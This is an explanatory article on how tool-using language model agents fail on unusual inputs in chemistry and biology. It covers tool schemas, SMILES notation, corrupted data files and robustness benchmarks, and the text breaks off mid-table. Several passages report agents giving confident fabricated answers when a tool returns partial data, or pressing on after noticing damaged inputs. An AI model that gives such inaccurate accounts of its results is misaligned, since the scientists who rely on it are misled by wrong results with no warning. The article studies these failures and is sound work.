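# How tool-using language model agents handle unusual inputs in technical fields

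## Tool-using agents and what makes an input unusual

A tool-using language model agent is a language model together with the software that lets it call outside programs in a loop until it submits an answer. Laboratories connect such agents to chemistry packages, sequencing pipelines, simulators and databases. The model only produces text. The surrounding code, called the harness, assembles the prompt, runs the tools, keeps track of state and ends the run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as the model plus the harness, and either part can cause an error.

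A tool-using agent can handle hundreds of ordinary requests correctly and then fail on a charged molecule, a truncated file or a database whose interface changed overnight. Often nothing in the answer shows the error. Wrong results that come with no error message are called silent failures, and they cause much of the difficulty with unusual inputs.

### One pass through the loop

Suppose a chemist asks an agent for the energy of the acetate ion, which is acetic acid minus one proton and carries a charge of −1. The harness sends the model this request together with a description of each available tool. A description has a name, a sentence or two on what the tool does, and a schema: a machine-readable list of the tool's arguments, with their types and permitted values. For an invented energy calculator it could look like this:

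```json
{
  "name": "compute_energy",
  "description": "Computes the energy of one molecule.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "smiles": {"type": "string"},
      "charge": {"type": "integer"},
      "method": {"type": "string", "enum": ["fast", "accurate"]}
    },
    "required": ["smiles", "charge", "method"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

SMILES notation represents a molecule as a line of characters. The model answers with a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and gives a value for each argument. Here the values are `CC(=O)[O-]`, −1 and `accurate`. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a process in which the developer's code extracts the arguments, runs the program and passes the output back to the model. The model receives the schema and the output but not the tool's source code, so it isn't told about an assumption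 in that code, such as which units it uses, unless the schema or output includes it.

The tool's output is called the agent's observation. The harness adds it to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which either makes another call or writes its final answer. This loop ends when the model's reply doesn't end in a tool request. A token limit or a refusal also stops it, so a run can end without a final answer. The full record of actions and observations in a run is called the trajectory.

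In *AI Agent Systems*, Xu (2026) writes the same cycle in symbols. At step *t* the agent takes an observation *o*ₜ from its environment, retrieves the relevant memory *m*ₜ, and draws a proposed action from the model's policy, *a*ₜ ~ π(· | *o*ₜ, *m*ₜ). A validation step compares the proposal with the tool's schema and runs any other checks. The harness executes the action only after validation, and the outcome updates the environment and memory.

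OpenAI's *Function calling* guide recommends a strict mode, which makes every call conform to its schema. In the acetate example, this rules out a charge written as "minus one" but still allows an incorrect charge of 0, because 0 is a valid integer. Given that charge, some chemistry programs would stop because the electrons no longer all pair up. Others would set a spin state automatically and return the energy of a different species, the neutral acetoxy radical.

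Tools come from many makers, and the Model Context Protocol is an open standard for connecting them to agents. In the Model Context Protocol architecture, a host application runs several clients, each linked to one server, and the servers offer the tools. The July release notes of the Model Context Protocol (2026) report close to half a billion downloads a month for its main software kits. That release also removed sessions, so each request is now independent. A server that has to keep track of something between requests, such as an open database transaction, returns an identifier that the model must copy into its later calls.

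In the Model Context Protocol's tool specification, a client requests the current tools with `tools/list` and runs one with `tools/call`. The list may change over time, so an agent can encounter tools that nobody considered during testing. The specification distinguishes protocol errors, which concern the structure of the request, from tool execution errors. Models are less likely to be able to fix protocol errors. Tool execution errors are flagged in the result, with feedback such as "date in wrong format" that lets the model correct the call and retry. A tool that runs normally but returns the wrong content produces neither kind of error.

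### Unusual compared with what?

Whether an input is unusual depends on the agent. A charged molecule is unusual for an agent that its developers tested on neutral drug candidates, but routine for one that serves an electrochemistry group. Calling an input unusual therefore requires a stated range of cases to compare it with. Engineers of automated vehicles call such a range the operational design domain, which describes the conditions in which the system should work properly. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes the same approach for AI systems in general, on the ground that most audits examine general properties of a system without considering where it will operate. For a chemistry agent, the range might list the elements, charges and file formats it should accept, the tool versions it works with, and the questions it should answer. An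 unusual input is then any request, data file, tool or tool response that is rare or absent in what the developers trained or tested the agent on.

A rare but valid input falls within the stated range but seldom occurs. If charged molecules make up 2% of requests, a large enough random sample of requests will contain some. An out-of-distribution input comes from a different range of cases than the training or test data, such as a metal complex sent to an agent trained and tested only on organic molecules. Taking more samples from the old range won't produce such inputs.

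The second category is hard to apply to large language models because few people know what the training text contained. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by training a small model from scratch on TinyStories, a corpus of machine-written stories with practically no typing errors, so any typo the researchers add lies outside what the model has seen. Nobody can do that with a frontier model, so in practice it is safer to call an input out-of-distribution relative to a documented test set and leave open whether something like it occurred in pretraining. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also counts new programming interfaces and tools as distribution shift for language models, so a familiar question about a familiar molecule can still be out-of-distribution if the tool used to answer it has changed.

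Deliberate attacks, such as hiding instructions in a web page to hijack an agent, are a separate subject. The attacker picks the input because it causes failure, and the frequency of such inputs depends on the attacker's effort rather than on the mix of work a laboratory sends. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) also excludes attacks and measures behaviour under natural variation and incidental faults.

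### Five kinds of unusual input

Rare entities and notations come from the user's request. For example, phospho-SMAD3 is the protein SMAD3 with a phosphate group attached, and a tool that shortens the name to SMAD3 changes the biological question. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) audited 15 biology tools through an agent running Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. In one test, the search function of ChIP-Atlas, a database of experiments on where proteins bind to DNA, could not distinguish a molecule from its chemically modified version, so the agent received irrelevant records for a valid query.

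An agent may be given a corrupt sequence file, or a folder containing a decoy, a second file that looks right but belongs to something else. *BioAgent Bench* (2026), a set of bioinformatics tasks, tested both cases. The agent recognised the corrupted input in 7 of 10 tasks and wrongly used the decoy in 2 of 10. Ten tasks are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that an agent can miss corrupted data and use the wrong file.

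Some tools are unusual because they are seldom used, such as a laboratory's own script for fitting spectra from one old instrument. The nearest thing to evidence on how models handle such tools comes from a vendor. Anthropic publishes schemas for common operations such as running shell commands and has optimised its models on thousands of successful trajectories that use them. It reports, without giving figures, that its models call these tools more reliably and recover from errors more gracefully than they do with custom tools that do the same job. OpenAI suggests showing a model fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn and letting it search for the rarely used ones. This saves space in the prompt, but the model can't see the spectrum script until it searches for it.

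When a tool changes or fails, the agent may get a clear error, such as a timeout or a refused permission, or it may get no warning, as when an interface returns only the first 1,000 of 10,000 matching records without saying so. This difference probably explains why two results from 2026 seem to conflict. Rabanser and colleagues injected interface, authentication and tool-calling faults with a probability of 20% and found that most of their 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored near the ceiling. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), however, found that 6–26% of runs with a faulty tool ended in a confident fabrication. The type of fault mattered more in that study than the model. Faults that returned partial data pushed fabrication as high as 38%, while outright denials mostly led to an honest report of failure.

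Finally, some requests have no valid answer. KEGG, a database of metabolic pathways, has a suite on its website for reconstructing and colouring pathway maps, but its official API does not offer these tools. An agent that reaches KEGG only through the API cannot colour a map with the suite and should report that. Agents tend to produce something anyway. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports that agents warned about a suspect tool result still answered wrongly 70.1% of the time. A short prompt that permitted the answer "cannot be determined" reduced this to 18.2%. Much of the failure therefore came from a habit of giving a number, even though the agents had often noticed the warning.

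The kinds combine easily. A rare molecule may need a seldom-used tool, which then returns half the data.

### Why technical fields are hard

In technical notations, small differences can change the meaning. In SMILES, `CO` is methanol, `[Co]` is a cobalt atom and `[C-]#[O+]` is carbon monoxide. A parser rejects invalid strings, but a mistake that produces another valid molecule passes every format check.

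Databases and programs also have conventions that specialists know but the interfaces leave out. Singh and colleagues found that the BiGG database of metabolic models returns an empty organism field for one model, iRC1080, although the organism appears elsewhere on the BiGG website. A curator would recognize the blank as a quirk of the interface, but an agent may well take it to mean that the organism is unknown. The researchers confirmed 91 failures by hand, including 52 in the databases' programming interfaces and 25 in the wrappers that connect those interfaces to the agent. In only a handful did the agent misread adequate output. These counts are not failure rates, because the researchers picked the tools and tests for documented signs of trouble. They do suggest that a better language model alone would leave many such failures unfixed, since the missing information never reaches it.

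The model also has less background knowledge here, because specialised facts and procedures rarely appear in training text (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*). *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) warns that performance can drop abruptly, not just gradually, on highly specialised jargon.

Errors are also harder to notice in technical fields. A customer who gets the wrong refund complains, but a reaction energy that is off by a factor of two goes into a table with forty others, where only someone with a sense of the right magnitude would notice it. *Plausible but Wrong* (2026), a case study of agents in astrophysics, therefore treats whether the agent failed and whether the failure is visible in the final output as separate questions.

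### What an average hides

Suppose 2% of an agent's inputs are rare and it fails on 60% of them, while it fails on 3% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is

0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 0.0414,

so it succeeds about 95.9% of the time. If the rare inputs were as easy as the others, the figure would be 97%. If the agent failed on every single one, it would be 95.1%. The whole distance between harmless and hopeless is two percentage points.

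A test on 500 randomly chosen inputs measures overall success with a standard error of about 0.9 points, which makes these agents hard to tell apart. Picking out the rare cases afterwards helps little, because there will be only about ten, and six failures in ten are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Yet the rare 2% of inputs account for 29% of all failures, and for a chemist who works only with such molecules, the agent is wrong more often than right. The remedy starts with splitting the inputs into strata, groups that share a stated property such as being charged, and testing enough of each. Testers can later weight the results to match real proportions. An overall success rate also hides severity, because it counts every failure equally. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes agent failures as heavy-tailed, mostly benign and occasionally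 catastrophic.

A success rate from one attempt per task has another blind spot: it can't distinguish an agent that always fails on certain tasks from one that sometimes fails on all of them. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced a measure for this. Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. If testers run each task *n* times and *c* of those runs succeed, the unbiased estimate is

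pass^k = average over tasks of C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Four successes in five runs give a pass^3 of 4/10, or 40%, for that task. The older pass@k asks for at least one success in *k* attempts. It suits problems where a program can recognise the right answer among several, and it rises with *k* while pass^k falls. At *k* = 1 both equal the ordinary success rate.

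Two agents that each succeed on 80% of single attempts can differ widely in pass^8, the chance of solving a task on all eight attempts. If an agent always solves four fifths of the tasks and never solves the rest, its pass^8 is still 80%. If it has an independent 80% chance of success on each attempt at every task, its pass^8 is 0.8⁸, or about 17%.

Real agents fall in between. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks of Yao and colleagues, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If every task had had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been 2%, so the model must have solved some tasks reliably and others rarely. *CORE-Bench* (2024), a technical benchmark, tests whether agents can reproduce the computations behind published research. On its hardest level, an agent using GPT-4o scored 22.2% on one attempt and 8.9% at pass^3.

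Those models are old. In mid-2026, Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and scored consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs. A task the agent always or never solves scores 1, and a task it solves half the time scores 0. Consistency remained low across all 15 models, even though accuracy had risen considerably over two years. However, the tasks were general assistance and customer service, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 have since had successors. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tracks how pass^k declines as tasks get longer.

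Like the plain success rate, pass^k averages over tasks, so a score for the whole test set hides how the agent does on a rare stratum. Computed within that stratum, pass^k shows how consistent the agent is. The 40% success on rare inputs in the example above could mean that the agent always succeeds on 40% of them and always fails on the rest, for a pass^3 of 40%, or that it has a 40% chance of success on each one, for a pass^3 of 6.4%. In the second case, running the agent again and comparing answers will often expose a problem, but in the first, the repeated runs may all give the same wrong number.

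## Reading rare names, notations and damaged files

Before an agent can run a chemistry tool on a molecule, it needs the molecule as text. The user may supply a name, a registry number or a drawing, which a parser for systematic names such as OPSIN or a database such as PubChem turns into a structure. *Molecular LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists two choices that come next: the protonation state, meaning which acidic hydrogens the molecule has kept, and the tautomer, meaning which of several easily interconverting forms to use. The model then writes the structure into the tool call one token at a time, where a token is a short run of characters that the model handles as a unit. The tool may convert the text again, for example into a file of three-dimensional coordinates. A mistake at any of these steps can give the next program a readable description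 of a different molecule.

### One character in alanine

The amino acid alanine has two mirror-image forms. In SMILES they are `C[C@H](N)C(=O)O` and `C[C@@H](N)C(=O)O`.

From left to right, `C` is a methyl carbon, the square brackets hold the central carbon with its hydrogen, `(N)` is a nitrogen branching off it, and `C(=O)O` is the acid group. The at-sign gives the handedness. Seen from the methyl carbon, the central carbon's other three neighbours, in the order written (hydrogen, nitrogen, acid carbon), run anticlockwise for `@` and clockwise for `@@`. The first string is L-alanine, which cells build into proteins, and the second is D-alanine. Both strings parse, and the two molecules have the same atoms, bonds, charge and mass, so a tool that computes any of these returns the same value for both. A docking program, which fits a molecule into a protein's pocket, may give quite different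 results for the two.

In a SMILES string, the meaning of the at-signs depends on the order in which the atom's neighbours are written. L-alanine is `N[C@@H](C)C(=O)O` when written from the nitrogen and `C[C@H](N)C(=O)O` when written from the methyl carbon. So two strings that differ by one character can describe different molecules, and two that look unrelated can describe the same one. Li and colleagues note that tokenizers fitted to ordinary prose can split the `Cl` of chlorine in two, or spread a bracketed atom and its stereochemical mark over several tokens.

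### Copied and rewritten structures

If writing a chemical structure is risky, an agent that already has the right string from a tool should copy it. *Building verifiable databases at scale from the chemical literature* (2025, since updated with models from 2026) tests whether agents do this. Chen, Leung and colleagues built ChemEAGLE, a system that extracts reactions from published figures. For comparison, they gave its chemistry tools to two general coding agents, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 5 and Codex running GPT-5.6-sol. The test set has 424 graphics with 3,613 reactions.

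The researchers then replayed the agents' tool calls on all 424 graphics. They counted a molecule as copied if it matched a structure that one of the agent's own tools had returned, and as written otherwise, including structures that the agent had edited. Most of the wrong molecules were written. For Claude Code, these made up 71.2% of wrong products and 76.9% of wrong reactants, and for Codex, 72.7% and 79.5%. Claude Code copied more of its products (58.5%) than it wrote, but 95.8% of the copied products were correct, compared with 85.3% of the written ones.

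Some of that gap may arise because an agent has most reason to write a structure itself when the recognition tool has returned nothing useful, and such drawings are probably harder. The tools also make mistakes. Among the catalysts and reagents drawn in the graphics, Claude Code wrote only 33.7% of the wrong structures itself and copied the rest from the tools, which lowers the share it wrote itself among all wrong molecules to 50.6%. The graphics come from ordinary research articles, a review and patents, so the replay shows how agents handle published chemistry in general and does not compare common molecules with rare ones.

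In a side test that comes closer to rare input, Chen and colleagues gave seven models chemical names that rule-based converters could not resolve and asked for the structures. The names were mostly shorthand for salts and organometallic reagents, such as nBu₄NPF₆, along with some abbreviations that have several meanings. Claude Sonnet 5 did best on the 41 names with a usable answer key. It gave valid structures for 39 of them, of which 33 were correct and six showed the wrong molecule.

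### Equivalent strings, different scores

Rewriting a molecule's notation can change a model's performance even when the molecule stays the same. In SMILES, benzene is either `C1=CC=CC=C1`, with alternating single and double bonds (the Kekulé form), or `c1ccccc1`, where lowercase letters mark an aromatic ring. Kikuchi, Yoshikai and colleagues (2025), in *Molecular notation can act as a shortcut in AI benchmark evaluation*, passed the strings of six public benchmarks through RDKit, a standard chemistry toolkit. The string changed in 58.7% of the 22,776 pairs that described the same molecule before and after. They then gave both versions to a fixed model that had learned to read a SMILES string and reproduce the molecule. On SIDER, a benchmark of drug side effects, the model recovered the right connectivity for 19.2% of the original strings and 94.7% of the rewritten ones. It had trained on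 RDKit's notation and appeared far less capable when tested in any other.

On ClinTox, a benchmark of drug toxicity, the original notation raised the score instead. All 96 compounds with fully Kekulé strings were labelled toxic, and they made up 85.7% of the toxic compounds. A classifier could therefore do well by recognising the notation. The researchers rewrote the 17 such compounds in the test set in aromatic form and changed nothing else. The predicted probability of toxicity fell for all 17. The model's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random toxic compound above a random harmless one, dropped from 0.967 to 0.663, where 0.5 is chance.

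These were specialised chemical language models, so the figures don't carry over to a general agent reading SMILES, but they do apply to tools that an agent may call. If a toxicity predictor has learned such a shortcut, an agent can change its prediction by rewriting a string into a chemically equivalent one. The agent also can't easily find out which notation a published predictor expects. Kikuchi and colleagues surveyed 174 studies and found that in 71 of them, neither the article nor the supplement described how the strings had been prepared.

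### Rare concepts

Sometimes a name or string is intact, but the model has learned little about what it refers to. During pretraining, a fact's contribution to the average weight update is proportional to its share of the text. Badhe and colleagues describe how updates from more common material can overwrite what the model learned from rare facts, and how a model can lower its training loss by predicting a typical continuation instead of the specific one.

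A model's sampling method can stop it from producing a rare name that it has only weakly learned. Under nucleus sampling, a common setting, the model draws only from the most probable tokens that together reach a chosen total probability, say 95%. If three common disease names share 96% of the probability and the correct rare one has 2%, the rare name never appears, however often the agent repeats the task.

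In the MIMIC-RD study, which Badhe and colleagues cite, open-source models failed to predict about 60% of the rare diseases recorded in patients, even though the prompt contained the relevant signs and symptoms. Current frontier models may well do better, and an agent with access to a disease database can look up what its model never learned. But if the model has already made a fluent guess at a common disease, the agent has no reason to start the search.

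### The right tool on the wrong record

A laboratory may have two samples labelled "March control". An agent asked to reanalyse the March control can choose the correct program, fill in every argument validly and process the wrong sample. Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, call this an entity binding failure. With *t* for the tool the agent chose, *e* for the record it acted on, and stars for the intended ones, the failure occurs when

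*t* = *t*\* and *e* ≠ *e*\*.

It is a special case of a wrong argument value and, like the wrong charge for acetate, it passes the schema.

One study tested five models, including versions of Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet and the older Llama 3.3 70B, on 60 tasks in email, calendars, documents, customer records and issue tracking. No run chose the wrong tool. Under four methods in which the agent had to act, it acted on the wrong record in 24.0–26.0% of runs. The errors were concentrated in a few kinds of task. They occurred in 90–100% of runs where the right calendar event depended on dates, in 20% where two people had the same name, and in none where document versions were similar.

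The overall failure rate depends heavily on that mix and on how the experiment scored requests with no identifiable target. The researchers counted any action on these requests as a failure, although these four methods gave the agent no option to ask. The reported figures imply that such requests made up 5 of the 60 tasks and account for about 8 of the 26 percentage points. The tasks were also office tasks, and laboratory records with near-identical sample codes might be easier or harder.

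### Ten pipelines with damaged inputs

*BioAgent Bench* tests agents on whole bioinformatics pipelines, from raw data to a results table. On clean inputs in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 completed all the required steps and GPT-5.2 completed 92.5% of them. The designers told the grading model, GPT-5.1, to prioritize completion over correct results, so these scores mostly measure whether the agents ran the steps and produced a file.

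The designers then changed the inputs in three ways: they damaged data files, added decoys, and padded the prompt with 800 to 1,900 words of background that was on topic but useless. They ran each task once with each change. They also ran nine of the unmodified tasks four times each and measured how much the results overlapped. The repeated runs used GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's Codex CLI harness, and the others apparently did too.

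| Pipeline | Damage to the input | Noticed? | Decoy avoided? | Change in steps completed with padding (points) | Overlap between repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's mouse models | Statistics replaced by constant values | No | Yes | −12.5 | 0.16 |
| Comparative genomics of bacteria | 1,600 extra A bases inserted | No | No | −20 | 0.004 |
| Cystic fibrosis variant | Metadata scrambled | No | Yes | 0 | 1.00 |
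| Gene expression in a yeast | About 90% of bases unreadable | Yes | Yes | −100 | 0.98 |
| Evolved *E. coli* | About 90% of bases unreadable | Yes | Yes | +75 | 0.00 |
| Human genome variants | About 90% of bases unreadable | Yes | Yes | −20 | Not repeated |
| Soil and water microbes | About 90% of bases unreadable | Yes | No | −100 | 0.40 |
| Single-cell muscle data | Every count set to 777 | Yes | Yes | −100 | 0.11 |
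| Transcript counts | About 90% of bases unreadable | Yes | Yes | 0 | 1.00 |
| Dolphin virus | About 90% of bases unreadable | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0.67 |

In six of the seven damaged inputs that the agent noticed, the fault was obvious because most of the sequence had turned into the letter N, which stands for an unreadable base, and every quality score was zero. The three it missed still loaded and looked roughly like data. The 1,600 extra bases are the hardest to see because they are a tiny part of a bacterial genome, but even one inserted base can shift the reading of the whole gene it lands in.

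The agent often continued after noticing the damage. In three tasks it flagged the problem, then tried other analyses or downloaded reference data. In the transcript task it continued until a program failed. It stopped early on the yeast data, whose sequences were unusable, and on the single-cell data, which it recognised as corrupted. The system prompt's instruction to derive missing or ambiguous inputs with other tools may have encouraged the agent to continue.

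Both decoy errors were binding failures of the kind that Suresh Babu and Indukuri describe. In comparative genomics, the agent selected every file with a certain ending, including an *E. coli* genome that didn't belong. In the microbe task, it searched a virus database for a question about bacteria.

Padding the tasks with a thousand words of irrelevant text cut the share of steps completed by an average of 28 percentage points. Nearly all of the drop came from three tasks that failed completely, in which the agent kept restating the instructions and then quit. Completion rose by 75 points in the *E. coli* task, but the irrelevant text is unlikely to have caused that gain. Each task was run only once, so ordinary variation between runs could explain much of these changes.

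That variation was large. The benchmark measures overlap as the number of items found in both results divided by the number found in either. The reported mean is 0.43, which is the score for two runs that each report ten genes and share six (6/14). Few tasks scored near the mean. Three were close to perfect agreement, and four scored 0.16 or below. The mean also seems to count the human genome task, which was not repeated, as zero, and without that task it is 0.48. In comparative genomics the measure compares written descriptions of genes, so differences in wording may have lowered the score. Even so, the same agent often gave a substantially different answer when it repeated a task on undamaged inputs.

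GPT-5.2 has had several successors, so these rates may no longer hold. A laboratory testing its current agent would learn most from repeating the three cases that the GPT-5.2 agent missed.

### Remedies

One way to stop agents from miscopying molecular structures is to have a program do the copying. ChemEAGLE draws a numbered box around each molecule in the graphic and stores the structure that the recognition tool returned for it. The language model refers to each molecule by its number, for instance reporting that molecule 5 is a product with a 71% yield, and a program inserts the stored structure. A harness can do the same with files and database rows by storing them and giving the model a short identifier for each.

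Chen and colleagues scored systems by F1, the harmonic mean of the share of reported reactions that are right and the share of true reactions found. With Claude Sonnet 5, ChemEAGLE reached 80.2%, while Claude Code with the same model and tools reached 47.7%. The two systems also differ in planning, prompts and checking, so references alone don't explain the gap. In a narrower experiment with Gemini 3.7 Flash, the researchers removed the drawn numbers and gave the model the identifiers and coordinates as text. F1 fell from 82.2% to 79.0%, and the share of molecules taken from a different reaction rose from 1.8% to 3.4%. Passing references therefore largely removes typing errors, but the agent can still pick the wrong number, and if the tool misread the drawing, the reference still points to the misread result.

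A toolkit's canonical SMILES is the single string it generates for each molecule, so a program can use it to recognise two spellings of L-alanine as the same compound. The string varies between toolkits and even between settings, so every program in a pipeline has to use the same toolkit and settings. Canonicalising doesn't correct a wrong molecule. If D-alanine is entered by mistake, the result is the canonical SMILES for D-alanine.

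Training a classifier to treat equivalent notations equally can lower its benchmark score. Kikuchi and colleagues trained a classifier on the output of MoLFormer, a large chemical language model, giving both ring notations equal weight. On ClinTox, the average difference between predictions for the two notations fell from 0.570 to 0.026. The AUROC on the original strings also fell, from 0.999 to 0.811, because the classifier could no longer rely on the notation. A team choosing between classifiers by their scores on the original strings would have picked the worse predictor.

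Input checks work best when they compare the input with something else, because a valid input can still be wrong. Every string in the SELFIES notation decodes to a valid molecule, which prevents crashes but also removes the warning that a malformed SMILES string would give. Li and colleagues recommend checking after each conversion that atom count, bond count, stereochemistry and charge are unchanged, and report that most agents lack such checks. Of these, only the stereochemistry check would help with alanine. When a model corrects an atom, ChemEAGLE's validator requires it to identify the atom and repeat its current symbol, so a correction aimed at the wrong atom usually fails.

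For data files, simple programs would have caught much of what the agent in *BioAgent Bench* missed. A test for columns that never vary would find the constant statistics, and comparing the sample names with the request may expose scrambled metadata. Detecting the inserted bases requires a checksum from whoever produced the file. The harness can block the pipeline from starting when a check fails, which also stops agents that notice a problem but would otherwise continue.

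When the request itself is ambiguous, the agent has to ask. Suresh Babu and Indukuri tested a gate that allows an action only if the best candidate's score reaches a threshold τ and exceeds the runner-up's by a margin δ. Actions on the wrong record fell to zero, but task success also fell, from about 74% to 31.7%. A stricter version that also required recorded evidence for each choice achieved 26.0%. The researchers report no needless questions, but they counted a question as needless only if the request had a single plausible target. Their figures show that the first gate stopped the agent from acting in about 60% of all runs even though the instruction and records identified the right target, and a chemist who gets a question on most requests will soon start approving them without reading them.

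The gate's scores came from prompting the model, but a score fitted to known errors can be far more selective. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate whether each extracted reaction was correct, using features such as whether the structure came from a tool. Four chemists then reviewed only the 35% of reactions with medium or low scores. Accuracy rose from 81.7% to 96.6%, and the process took about four minutes per graphic, compared with 34 minutes for annotation by hand. The scores were well calibrated on graphics held out from training, but those graphics came from the same collection, so a laboratory with more unusual molecules would need to check the calibration again. The classifier did worst on misread structures that were valid but wrong, which are the errors that matter most for unusual inputs. About one in seven reactions with such an error received a high score and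 skipped review.

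## Choosing the tool and filling in its arguments

An agent that has the right molecule still has to write a tool call for it. The model reads the names, descriptions and schemas in its prompt and generates the call token by token, usually the tool's name first and then the arguments. With *h* for everything in the prompt, *t* for the tool and *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on for the argument values, the probability of a given call is

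P(call | *h*) = P(*t* | *h*) × P(*v*₁ | *h*, *t*) × P(*v*₂ | *h*, *t*, *v*₁) × …

Small error rates add up within a single tool call. If a tool has ten arguments and the model fills each one correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others, only about 82% of calls to that tool are entirely correct.

Each of these probabilities depends on the model's training as well as on the prompt. Training text contains many calls to popular tools, so the model can predict well what a normal call looks like. For a laboratory's own script, the model may have only the name and description to work from.

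A familiar tool can also need an unusual value for an argument. Many quantum chemistry programs ask for the spin multiplicity, which is usually one more than the number of unpaired electrons. Ordinary organic molecules have none, so most example inputs set the multiplicity to 1 or leave it out. Oxygen gas has two unpaired electrons, so its multiplicity should be 3. If a model follows the usual pattern and enters 1, the schema accepts it and the program returns the energy of an excited form of oxygen.

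The less a model knows about a tool, the more it depends on the documentation, which may be wrong or vague. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) collects bug reports from agent software. In one, the description of a time argument gave "1h ago" as the default. Agents sent that value, but the tool accepted only forms such as `-1h`. In another, a database server offered nine related tools with vague descriptions, and models picked the wrong one until a developer added notes on when not to use each.

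### Disturbing the tool call in 22 ways

Zhou and colleagues treat tool use as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information. It has these parts:

- The **state** *s* covers what the user really wants, how each tool really works and whether each service is running. The agent never sees it directly.
- The **observation** *o* is what the agent does see: the conversation, the list of tools and the output of earlier calls. The state determines it through a function O(*o* | *s*).
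- An **action** *a* is a tool name with a set of arguments.
- The **transition** P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) runs the tool and produces the next state.
- The **reward** R(*s*, *a*) scores whether the call was correct, and may also count its cost or delay.

The model chooses each action based on the history of observations and actions so far, π(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ). Different states can produce the same observation, as when two versions of an energy tool differ only in their unstated units.

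The benchmark alters each part in turn. It starts from 199 tasks from five older benchmarks, and each task has a known correct call. The tasks are general and single-turn, so the agent doesn't have to carry results through a long analysis. They also offer few tools, with averages between 2.8 and 7.8 across the five sources. In one task, the user wants the type of a gene mutation, and the agent must choose between `mutation_type.find` and a tool that lists collectable items in a video game.

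Zhou and colleagues applied 22 types of perturbation to these tasks where applicable, producing 3,522 perturbed tasks, and ran 21 models on all of them. They scored the calls with fixed rules. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell compared with the unchanged tasks.

| Part disturbed | Types | What changes | Average drop, 21 models | Drop, o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 4 | Typos in the request; paraphrases of the request, tool description or argument description | 3 | 5 |
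| Action | 6 | A second tool with the same name and faulty documentation; extra tools with related functions | 15 | 16 |
| Reward | 6 | Names and descriptions that mislead about which tool is cheaper or faster | 41 | 33 |
| Transition | 6 | Timeout, rate limit, refused login, server error, malformed output, schema mismatch | 29 | 28 |

Twenty of the models have between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and the other is o4-mini, which OpenAI released in April 2025. The models scored only 52–78% on the unchanged tasks. All are far behind the best models of December 2026, so the drops don't measure current failure rates. The contrast between the groups is more informative, though each group needs a closer look.

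The small drop for wording combines a larger drop for typos with almost no change for paraphrased tool descriptions. All 21 models lost accuracy, by about 8 points on average, when the request contained typos such as "teh" and "mutaiton". The instructions for generating the typos ruled out changes to numbers, proper nouns and technical terms, so the result doesn't cover misspelt compound or gene names.

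The wording of a description can still matter. Zhou and colleagues cite measurements by Faghih and colleagues in which rewording descriptions changed how often models used a tool by up to a factor of ten. Wording probably matters most when several tools could plausibly do the job, as in a package with four similar functions for optimising a geometry. Almost any description is enough when the alternative is clearly irrelevant, such as a list of video game items.

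The drop of about 40 points for misleading metadata comes largely from models relying on tool names. In a typical case, the user asked for the cheapest option, and the list contained the original tool and a copy whose name ended in `_Budget` but whose description gave a higher cost. Models often chose the copy.

Two of the six types in this group abbreviate the name of the correct tool, and they caused the largest drops. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the list contains both `mutation_type.find` and `mut_type.find`, and only the abbreviated one counts as correct. The request mentions neither cost nor speed, so picking the full name is hardly careless. MUA-RL-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model trained for tool use, lost over 50 points on the abbreviated types and 23–40 points on the other four. On three of those four, o4-mini lost only 10–16 points.

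The baseline is also slightly off, because a quarter of the 199 tasks come from a benchmark that has no metadata versions but still count towards the accuracy on unchanged tasks. Misleading names are clearly a weakness of these models, but the 40-point figure may overstate it.

For run-time errors, the harness intercepted the model's first call and returned a fixed error message. The model got full credit if its next turn contained the correct call and none if it gave up. An agent that honestly reported an unavailable tool therefore scored zero, even when the error was invalid credentials, which retrying would rarely fix. So the drop of about 30 points mostly reflects how readily a model retries, which is only one part of recovering from errors.

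Larger models weren't reliably more robust. The 8-billion-parameter version of LoopTool, another model trained for tool use, scored 71.4% on unchanged tasks and 28.5% with misleading metadata. The 32-billion version scored 77.9% and 27.0%.

### Five ways to get an argument wrong

Choosing the right tool leaves the arguments. Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, sorted argument errors into five categories. Three annotators read the trajectories of ToolLLaMA, an early model trained to call web services, and refined the categories until they agreed almost perfectly. Applied to the energy calculator from the acetate example, and supposing that it also has an optional solvent argument, the categories are:

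| Failure | Example | Main cause in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The call leaves out `charge` | The documentation doesn't describe a required argument |
| Redundant information | The call sets a solvent that the chemist never mentioned | No single cause stands out |
| Hallucinated name | The call includes `spin`, which this tool doesn't have | The model itself |
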